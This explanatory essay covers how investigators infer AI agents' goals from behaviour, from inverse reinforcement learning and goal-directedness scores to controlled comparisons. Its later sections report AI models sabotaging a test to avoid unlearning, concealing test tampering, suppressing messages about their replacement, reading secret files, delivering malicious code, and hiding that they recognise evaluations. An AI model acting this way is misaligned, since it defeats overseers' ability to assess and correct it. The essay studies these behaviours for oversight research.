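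In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied IRL to gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square in a small maze, so the researchers knew what it was supposed to be doing. They recorded 3,194 decisions and used a form of maximum-entropy IRL to assign a value to each possible state of the maze, without a list of candidate goals. The values depended on readings from inside the model, so someone with only the footprint couldn't have done the same.

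The fitted values predicted 45.2% of the model's moves in states not used for fitting, when there were four possible moves. The method was able to represent the goal, since its accuracy in a separate experiment in a four-room maze rose from 45.4% to 96.0% when the researchers replaced the model's own moves with those of a perfect planner. The model also wasn't moving aimlessly. When the researchers interrupted its reasoning at various points and made it choose, it picked a move on a shortest route 76.7% of the time.

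Okcu and colleagues set β to 1. Other values changed the size of the inferred rewards but not their main finding, that the model's moves fitted its apparent beliefs and preferences better after it had reasoned than before. In three cases, the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, the model correctly answered yes. Noisy rationality treats such a move as random error, and a reward function fitted too closely to the record could treat it as a preference for walking into walls, but neither explains why the model made it.

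## Why observed behaviour fits many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning always returns a reward function, but other reward functions usually fit the same actions equally well. Some of these alternatives would produce the same behaviour in every situation. Others match the agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met so far, and some reverse its goal. A longer log of the agent's actions rules out some of these alternatives but not all.

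### Different rewards, same behaviour

The mildest ambiguity concerns units. If an agent gets 10 for finishing a report and 1 for saving a credit, doubling both rewards won't change how it ranks its options. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a less obvious change called potential shaping, which adjusts the reward for every step:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

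Here s is the state the agent leaves, a is its action, s′ is the state it enters, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Φ assigns 0 to final states and can assign any number to other states. In effect, the agent gains Φ on entering a state and loses it on leaving, so these amounts cancel out over a completed task. Only the amount for the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does.

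Suppose an agent tests a software patch and then releases it. If γ is 1, and Φ is 5 for "tested" and 0 for every other state, the rewards are:

- R₁: 0 for testing + 10 for releasing = 10
- R₂: 5 for testing + 5 for releasing = 10

Releasing an untested patch also earns 10 under both. R₂ gives the agent no more reason to test than R₁ does, even though it seems to describe an agent that values testing for its own sake. No observation could separate the two functions, because they always predict the same behaviour. An investigator can use either to forecast behaviour, but she shouldn't read the numbers in an inferred reward function as a list of final goals, because a function with the 5 somewhere else would fit equally well.

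Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that two reward functions rank every policy identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of rescaling, potential shaping and redistribution turns one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Unlike the other two changes, it can alter the ranking in a different environment, because the average depends on the environment.

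### Situations missing from the record

Suppose an agent can retry a failed upload or use a slower route that is worth 6 to it. Retries work half the time. One reward function gives 10 for a successful retry and 0 for a failed one. Another gives 5 for any retry, successful or not. Under both, retrying is worth 5 on average, so the agent takes the slower route. If the connection improves and retries work 90% of the time, retrying becomes worth 9 under the first function but stays at 5 under the second. The agent's earlier choices don't show whether it will now retry or keep using the slower route.

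Redistribution also lets the reward for an event that never happens take any value. If an agent has never had access to the payroll system, its record is equally consistent with a reward of 1,000 or −1,000 for emptying the company's accounts. In principle, more observation can fix this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Amin and Singh that observing an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments removes the ambiguity.

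### A planner for every goal

That remedy works only if the investigator knows the agent's planner, the procedure that turns its goal into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an investigator who doesn't know the planner but does know the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that haven't come up. Watching the agent would teach her nothing more. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

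The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs the observed policy. This planner produces the agent's behaviour from any reward function, so the behaviour can't rule any out.

The theorem allows some strange explanations. The table applies them to ROME, the coding agent that mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's servers. Rows two to four are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs, and the last row reverses the first.

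| Reward function | Planner | What it would mean for ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Positive for coins | Plans well | It mines because it wants coins |
| Zero for everything | Ignores the reward and outputs ROME's actual commands | It wants nothing and mines by reflex |
| 1 for whatever ROME does in each state, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | It wants to type exactly the commands it types |
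| −1 for whatever ROME does in each state, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | It hates every command it types |
| Negative for coins | Plans well for the opposite of its reward | It wants to avoid coins and fails every time |

An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function, and show that this doesn't solve the problem:

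1. Given any planner and reward function that fit, a few extra lines of code produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward function.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce any of the three degenerate pairs.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest explanation there is.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

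These steps don't prove that a degenerate pair is simpler than the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this informally, using people as their example. A sensible account of someone's goals and mistakes has to specify how strongly each bias affects them in different situations. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. That takes a lot of information which the policy alone doesn't supply.

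The argument is probably weaker for some software. The shortest description of a chess program may well be that it searches six moves ahead for a win, in which case the sensible explanation is as short as any. But the reversed explanation would be only slightly longer, and such a small difference is a poor reason to reject it.

Other definitions of simplicity don't help much either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the reflex explanation, because a planner that ignores its input takes no longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet this requirement.

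### What further assumptions buy

People often agree about each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality, called normative assumptions, that don't come from observation alone. One might be that an agent which fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Another might be that agents rarely achieve the exact opposite of what they want, which would rule out the last row of the table. Such assumptions can give a definite answer, but observers who share one can all be wrong, and assumptions that work for people may not work for a language model.

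Looking inside the agent can sometimes replace an assumption. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob has been betting as if his is stronger. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and expects to win, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and expects him to win. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above 50%, she wants the money. If it estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below 50%, she wants to flatter Bob. This inference works only if the parts of the procedure represent what they appear to represent, and an investigator with only a footprint can't see the procedure.

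Inverse reinforcement learning assumes a particular planner, which greatly narrows the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that if an agent really is noisily rational, its full policy determines its reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. The investigator can then rank all policies as the agent would in that environment, and the reversed reward function no longer fits.

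A wrong assumption about the planner can lead to a wrong conclusion about the goal. Skalse and Abate (2022) show that such a mistake is harmless only if the real planner acts as the assumed one would with an equivalent reward function. A wrong value of β meets this condition because it only changes the scale of the rewards, but many other mistakes do not.

To measure how large the errors can get, the 2024 paper uses a distance between reward functions that runs from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. Subtracting one function's values from the other's would be misleading, because doubling a reward function can change its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies, and two functions with tiny values can differ only slightly even if they rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild errors in the assumed planner can produce very large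 errors in the inferred reward.

For example, suppose an agent slightly prefers waiting for a slow machine to renting a fast one. A noisily rational agent with this preference would wait 51% of the time, but this agent also has a weak habit of picking the first option on its menu, which is renting, so it waits only 49% of the time. An investigator who assumes noisy rationality and has unlimited data will conclude that it prefers renting. If this is the only choice the agent faces, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is 1. The preference she gets wrong may not even be slight, because a strong preference pursued very unreliably would produce the same percentages.

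### Known goal, unknown beliefs

Knowing an agent's goal and planner still isn't enough to predict what it will do when its environment changes. Bellot and colleagues assume that the investigator can observe what an AI is trying to maximise and that the AI always chooses what it believes is best. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match what happened in training. But the investigator can't observe the rest of its beliefs about how the world works.

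In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to maximise the share of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure. After training, the AI moves to a clinic where every patient also takes a drug that guarantees healthy blood pressure. The table shows two sets of beliefs the AI might hold about five equally common types of patient. Nobody can see which type a patient is.

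| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers in training | Recovers with the drug, first beliefs | Recovers with the drug, second beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy | With B | With B | With B |
| 2 | Unhealthy | With B | With neither | With A |
| 3 | Unhealthy | With A | With B | With A |
| 4 | Healthy | With both | With both | With both |
| 5 | Unhealthy | With neither | With B | With A |

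Both sets of beliefs fit everything that happened in training. But under the first, A would cure 20% of patients at the new clinic and B 80%, so the AI would choose B. Under the second, A would cure 80% and B 40%, so it would choose A.

The record narrows the possibilities. In training, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure without the drug. B cured all of them and A cured half, which contributes 20 percentage points to B's advantage across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is healthy, so they could shift that advantage by up to 60 points in either direction. As far as the AI can tell, B's advantage is therefore between −40 and +80 points.

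Bellot and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. An investigator can rule out a decision if some alternative still looks better when she fills every gap in the data in favour of the decision she is testing. Otherwise she can't, because there are always two sets of beliefs that fit the record and lead to opposite choices. The more often the new condition occurred in training, the smaller the gaps. If more than two-thirds of the patients had started with healthy blood pressure and responded in the same way, she could have ruled out A.

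Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs may differ slightly from the frequencies in the training data, B's advantage could be anywhere from −55 to +88 points. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but the investigator doesn't know what, she can't rule out any decision, however much data she has.

Investigators usually can't observe what an AI is trying to maximise either, though they may know what its developers rewarded. Suppose the developers rewarded improvement in a biological marker, but the AI pursues its own notion of health. If at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the marker are also healthy by the AI's notion, the range is −64 to +82 points, which excludes some possibilities. Without any assumed link between the marker and the AI's notion, the range is −100 to +100, which excludes none. Knowing how a system was trained is therefore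 useful only with some evidence that the system learned roughly what the training rewarded.

Some questions about an AI's beliefs cannot be answered from its behaviour, such as whether it expects its decision about a person to turn out equally well if that person belonged to a different social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of behaviour is consistent with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense, so behaviour alone can never show that it intends to be unfair.

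### Agents and devices

The system may also have no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways to describe a system. A device reacts to its inputs according to fixed rules, while an agent has a goal and mostly takes the actions that best serve it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a curve. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. One of the networks in AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, only reacts to the current position, but it is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

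Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between the two descriptions, so the odds after observing a system's behaviour equal the likelihood ratio. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle could react only to its last move and what was in front of it, while described as an agent, it could have any one of the four balloons as its goal. The odds below are calculated from their published probabilities.

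| Behaviour | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the calculation allowed goals to change, it classified the triangle as an agent; otherwise, it classified the triangle as a device.

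The odds compare the two descriptions but don't measure how well either predicts the moves. For random movement, neither predicted them well, and the odds favoured "device" only because "agent" was slightly worse. The odds depend just as much on the list of goals. A guard whose job was to patrol in circles would be classified as a device, because patrolling isn't one of the four goals.

### Measuring goal-directedness

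MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. It measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than guessing at random does:

score = average of [ln P(action | goal, β) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)]

The score uses the noisy-rationality formula for the probability of each action, with β set to the value that makes the score highest. If a run contains several decisions, their scores are added up. Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and turns towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictions have an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

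The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so an investigator can convert it back into a ratio. A score of 0.19 means that each turn favours the cheese hypothesis over random movement by a factor of about 1.2 on average. After 20 independent turns, the ratio would be about 47. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent avoidance is no accident either, and suggest adding a minus sign to distinguish the two.

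In a test of the measure on a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the agent's moves became more random. It also fell when the goal grew from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still moved optimally, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score stayed high with the larger goals when the method was used to find the best-fitting goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal of only those squares predicted its moves better than its actual goal did.

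The score depends heavily on which possible goals the investigator considers. If "take exactly these actions" counts as a goal, every predictable system gets the maximum score, just as ROME's behaviour fits the goal of typing exactly what it typed. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the investigator leaves out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. Calculating the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a log alone isn't enough.

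Rajcic and Søgaard object that, in a maze without cheese, a wandering mouse fits the goal of finding cheese as well as a determined one. MacDermott and colleagues have a partial answer, since their score is zero for any goal the system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so a zero doesn't distinguish a mouse that lacks the goal from one that has no chance to show it.

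Rajcic and Søgaard's example with two mice is more worrying for anyone investigating agents that work together. One mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese. The other mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide which, an observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study agents in realistic simulations without assuming that the agents have internal goals.

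Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on the observer's choices. MacDermott and colleagues largely concede this, since they treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that there is none. Some attributions are still better than others, because evidence can count against them. An investigator who says that a mouse wants cheese may be wrong if someone moves the cheese and the mouse doesn't follow it. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

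### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome some of these problems by examining a model's internal states as well as its moves. They told OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which Okcu and colleagues also studied, to reach a goal square in mazes of various sizes. In an earlier post, *Introducing Project Telos*, they explain that they look for goals instead of reward functions because many reward functions can fit one goal. They also describe a map of the model's preferred moves in which two neighbouring squares pointed at each other, so an agent that followed it would go back and forth forever. It is unclear how many such mistakes a system can make before "it wants to reach the goal" stops being a good description.

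In the main study, the model moved less accurately in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model probably wasn't just favouring certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs.

Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, which no longer had any use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another maze, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. An investigator with only the log might infer that the model valued keys for their own sake. The moves also fit the explanation Arghal and colleagues suggest, that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Collecting keys would then be more like a habit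 than a goal.

To find out how the model represented the maze, researchers trained a classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal states. The reconstructions were rough, with about 70% of squares labelled correctly, but they usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed maze. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate internal map.

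That explanation is plausible but not established. With only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% on average. When the researchers edited the internal states to shift the position of the model or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they edited every layer of the network at once. The classifier may have been detecting information that the model wasn't using in that form.

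In their follow-up study, Okcu and colleagues estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best move according to its own apparent beliefs and preferences. Averaged over all decisions, this loss fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards. In the 2,465 decisions where their classifiers identified the model's situation correctly both before and after reasoning, the loss after reasoning was still 0.29. Wrong beliefs about its situation therefore can't explain all the model's poor moves. Unless the inferred preferences were wrong, some of the loss seems to come from how the model turns beliefs and preferences into an action.

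## Designing tests that separate rival goals

If two goals predict the same action, observing that action has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help distinguish them, no matter how often the agent repeats it. An investigator who can change the agent's situation can look for one in which the goals predict different actions. Arghal and colleagues did this by removing the locked door from the maze but leaving the key. With the door in place, the model needed the key to reach the goal, so no number of extra runs could have shown that it sometimes collected keys it didn't need.

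### What an experimenter can identify

Most research on inverse reinforcement learning has used data from one fixed environment, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) worked out what an observer could learn by choosing the environments. The right environments can separate reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but no choice of environments can determine the scale of the rewards or rule out a reward function that is the same everywhere.

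In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, which lies on the way. Moving the walls distinguishes these explanations. When x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four, the agent goes to y. It must therefore value y, and the distances set a lower bound on how much it values y relative to x.

In their strongest result, the experimenter can decide where every action leads and can see what the agent would do in every state. She then proceeds as follows:

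1. She pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Each experiment eliminates half the candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way.
2. In each remaining state, she lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. She adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best state, the current state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

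Each experiment can include a separate gamble for every state, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of about 0.001, the experimenter would need roughly 30 experiments. The method assumes that rewards depend only on the state, which rules out potential shaping.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that no real investigator has this much control, so they also consider an experimenter who must choose from a limited set of environments. She does nearly as well as possible by always choosing the one guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. To show the benefit of this strategy, they simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1, and first tried to recover the rewards from a single maze. Across more than a thousand combinations of maze and settings, even the best estimate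 was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

All of this assumes that the agent behaves optimally. The search for the right odds discards half the remaining range after every choice, so one mistake can permanently exclude the correct value. Mistakes are most likely near the end of the search, when the two options are almost equally good. A noisily rational agent with β = 2 picks the better of two options that differ by 0.1 only 55% of the time. Repeating each choice would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't help with an agent whose rationality is unknown. If an agent always chose what it liked least, the method would rank the states in reverse order.

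### Making a goal show early

An experimenter can also redesign an environment in advance so that any agent in it reveals its goal sooner. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, proposed measuring this by worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take while its path still fits the best route to more than one goal.

Their example is an airport where passengers walk to either the domestic or the international gates. The grid below gives the same results. An agent starts at S, moves one square at a time, and wants to reach either A or B.

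```
A . . . B
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . S . .
```

Both goals are six moves away, four up and two sideways. The agent can go straight up for four moves before it has to turn, and until then an observer can't tell which goal it has. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 4. If the experimenter puts a barrier directly above S, the agent has to start by moving left or right. No shortest path to A includes a move to the right, and none to B includes a move to the left, so an observer can tell the goal from the first move. The worst-case distinctiveness falls to 0, and both goals are still six moves away.

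Keren and colleagues allow only barriers that don't lengthen the shortest path to any goal, so an agent with an innocent goal doesn't have to travel farther. Such barriers often don't exist or are hard to find. In four families of test problems, their better search method found an improvement in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the family.

On a company's server, administrators might separate two possible goals by changing the passwords. Suppose an agent needs the same storage password to back up a database as to copy it to an outside account. If administrators issue a separate password for each task, the agent's first password request shows which one it is about to do, as long as the backup password doesn't work for outside accounts.

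The measure assumes that the agent acts optimally, that each action has only one possible result, and that the observer sees everything. The barrier in the grid does not help against an agent willing to take two extra moves to hide its goal. The agent can go left once, up four times and right once, reaching the middle of the top row with both goals still two moves away. This hides its goal for six moves, as long as it could have without the barrier.

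Later work relaxes these assumptions. Keren and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, allow for agents that take poor routes, whether naively or on purpose. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses a model of how the agent actually behaves, for example with impatience that changes over time. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* is closest to an investigator's situation. It counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal, and improves the environment by adding sensors.

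### From rival goals to a comparison

Nobody can list all the routes open to a language model with access to the internet, so an investigator can't usually calculate its worst-case distinctiveness. She can still use the same idea:

1. Write down the rival goals, along with dull explanations such as a misunderstanding or a habit.
2. Find a change to the situation for which they predict different actions.
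3. Make that change and keep everything else the same.
4. Run both versions many times, because a language model can act differently each time.
5. Compare how often the action occurs in each version, with a margin of error.

Suppose an agent keeps renting extra processors while it writes a report to a deadline. If it is renting them to meet the deadline, an extra week should reduce the renting. If it wants processors for their own sake, the extra week should make little difference. Say it rents them in 24 of 40 runs with the original deadline and 6 of 40 with the later one. The rate falls by 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 26 to 64. If there were only ten runs of each version, and it rented processors in six and two of them, the interval would be about 1 to 79 points.

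The guarantee test for side effects is one case of this procedure, in which the change consists of making some outcome certain.

### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a large scale at UK AISI in *Propensity Inference*. They studied unsanctioned behaviour, in which a model acts against norms or people's intentions. In one of their 11 simulated settings, a model that picked out important messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company stop using the model. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. They varied 12 factors within these settings.

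| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions about avoiding misaligned behaviour |
| Whether its values conflict with people's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| Whether it faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
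| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether its written reasoning is supposedly private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

A factor counts as strategic if the theory of instrumental convergence implies that it should affect whether the action is worth taking. The researchers describe this classification as a judgement call.

Some factors have as many as eight settings, so there are more than seven million possible combinations. The researchers therefore chose each setting at random, independently of the others, in 628,653 runs across 23 models. They fitted the results with a logistic regression:

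odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for the model and the scenario, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. Changing a setting so that its c rises by 0.69 doubles the odds. They measured effects as changes in odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change in behaviour than a rise from 50% to 54%, though both are four percentage points. Each effect came with a 95% interval.

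Strategic factors contributed slightly more than half of what the 12 factors explained, and between 30% and 70% for most models. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that this split depends on which factors the researchers chose. The individual results are therefore more useful. Giving the model a goal changed the odds by a factor of about 1.5, and so did a conflict between its values and people's. When either had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence also had large effects.

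Whether the action would work made little difference to what the models did. This is the most interesting result for inferring goals, because an agent that suppresses a message in order to stay in use has no reason to do so if the company will replace it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues treat the result as some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent features of the story than to consequences. But they note that their cues about whether an action would work were often subtle, and they don't know whether the models understood them.

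These effects were measured from the models' actions, which other language models classified. The explanation of one of the largest effects also relies on the models' written reasoning. When a user asked for an email opposing a purchase of GPUs, recent Claude models almost always complied unless their values conflicted with the user's. If they did conflict, the models often asked for clarification instead, which the study counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent. After reading the models' reasoning, the researchers thought this behavior might be benign.

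The method also risked circular reasoning. In early versions of the scenarios, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers modified the scenarios until the models misbehaved. If someone adjusts a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat wasn't the cause, because the adjustments suited the version with the threat. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried out their modifications on randomly chosen settings and models. The scenarios are still artificial, and the results don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

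In its summary, AISI interprets the results as support for the view that earlier examples of misbehaviour partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is more cautious and says it offers no direct evidence on such questions. That caution seems right, because it mattered little whether the action would work.

### Model forensics

An incident responder usually wants to explain what one model did in one situation, so averages over 23 models are of limited use. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Aditya and Gerson call this kind of work model forensics and apply it to four cases. In each case, they read the model's reasoning to find possible motives, then look for a change under which those motives would lead to different behaviour.

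| What the model did | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 failed a maths test on purpose | Clearer signs that nobody wanted it to fail | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 concealed tampering with a test | An employee did the tampering, not an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 warned investors about a company's main client | The client tracked vehicles instead of people | 65% | 35% |
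| Kimi K2 Thinking read a secret number from a file | A casual game instead of a serious test | 76.8% | 56.5% |

The maths test came with a document saying that any model scoring above 50% would have to unlearn its skills instead of being deployed. R1's deliberate failures looked like self-preservation, but its reasoning suggested that it was unsure whether the user wanted it to fail. When Aditya and Gerson made the user's wishes clearer, the failures almost stopped. The rate of deliberate failure in OpenAI's o3 also fell, from 31.6% to 0%. Aditya and Gerson conclude that confusion explains nearly all of the behaviour. That may be too strong, because their edits also made the threat less prominent by placing it in a longer document or a list of old changes, which could have reduced deliberate failures even in a model trying to protect itself.

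In the tampering case, R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The earlier copy had made a test too easy so that nobody could use the results to deploy the model in weapons. R1 was then asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and it often said no. If it had been hiding the tampering only out of concern about weapons, it shouldn't have mattered much who did it. But R1 said no only about a sixth as often when an employee had done the tampering, while no other model's rate fell by more than about half. Aditya and Gerson tentatively suggest that R1 wanted to be consistent with its earlier self.

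Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve an email seeking investment, and learned from the company's files that its main client was monitoring an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Removing the ethical problem had about three times the effect of any other single change, but the recipient also mattered. Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% when it was going to a reporter, and 11% when it was going to landlords. Its objection seems to have been partly ethical and partly about whether the recipient was about to make a financial decision without knowing the facts.

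Changing one factor at a time could have missed part of this. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no significant difference at first, but it reduced the rate from 19% to 3% after the researchers had removed several of Kimi's other reasons to object. The regression in the 12-factor study adds up separate effects, so it has no term for a factor that matters only when others are absent.

The rates in the table come from what the models did, if R1's yes-or-no answer counts as an action, but the explanations for those rates depend more on the models' written reasoning. To check whether R1 trusted its earlier self more than an employee, Aditya and Gerson counted how often its reasoning expressed doubt about the note, and found similar rates of 12.2% and 16.6%. They also repeatedly replaced sentences about the earlier copy while R1 was reasoning, which reduced concealment from 46.9% to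 33.0%. This is better evidence than the count because it shows that the sentences affected what R1 did.

The models' statements sometimes didn't match their actions. Kimi K2.5's notes explaining its edits mentioned protecting investors every time, legal compliance 97% of the time and ethics only 84% of the time, though ethics had the largest effect on what it did. When required to rank its motives, it usually put human rights first. After Kimi K2 Thinking read the secret number from the file, it described doing so as legitimate about 80% of the time, but never when asked about the same behaviour in the third person.

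Reading the reasoning also showed when a change hadn't worked. In one attempt to clear up R1's confusion, the researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. R1 still failed on purpose in 34.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it often acknowledged the sentence but gave the threat more weight. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that confusion explained less than half of the deliberate failures. An investigator who can't read the reasoning can at best try several changes aimed at the same motive and see whether they have similar effects.

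### When the system suspects a test

A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as malware may when it detects that it is on an analyst's machine, and recent models often suspect they are being tested. In one UK AISI test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may not act on it. Investigators need what cheema calls evaluation invariance, where a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognized it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were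 72% and 11%.

If an agent suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour can be almost worthless as evidence of its goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful agent never attacks outsiders, while a reckless one attacks in 60% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in none where it does. If the reckless agent suspects a test in 2% of runs, five runs without an attack are about 84 times as likely to come from the careful agent. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, 100 runs without an attack are only about 11 times as likely to come from the careful agent, and if it always suspects one, no number of runs can distinguish the two.

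Comparing two versions of a situation is also harder when the agent suspects a test. In the example with the processors, about 15 runs of each version would give an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in the rental rate from 60% to 15%. If the agent suspects a test 96% of the time and rents nothing when it does, those rates become 2.4% and 0.6%, and the investigator needs about 700 runs of each version for the same chance.

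Changing a test to separate rival goals may well also change how strongly the agent suspects it is being tested. In a 12-factor study, Järviniemi and colleagues found that several factors changed how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested. A conflict between the model and its users, for example, raised the odds of a mention by a factor of up to about two. A model might therefore behave better after a change because the new version looks more like a test.

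The same problem makes it hard to tell whether newer models have improved. When UK AISI ran 100 simulated hacking exercises after its July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the later models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues, who investigated the incident, say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

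Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may do things it would otherwise avoid if it thinks nothing is real. In those exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. The investigators still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. Mythos 5 did so during the original incident, and one of its reasons was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real projects have.

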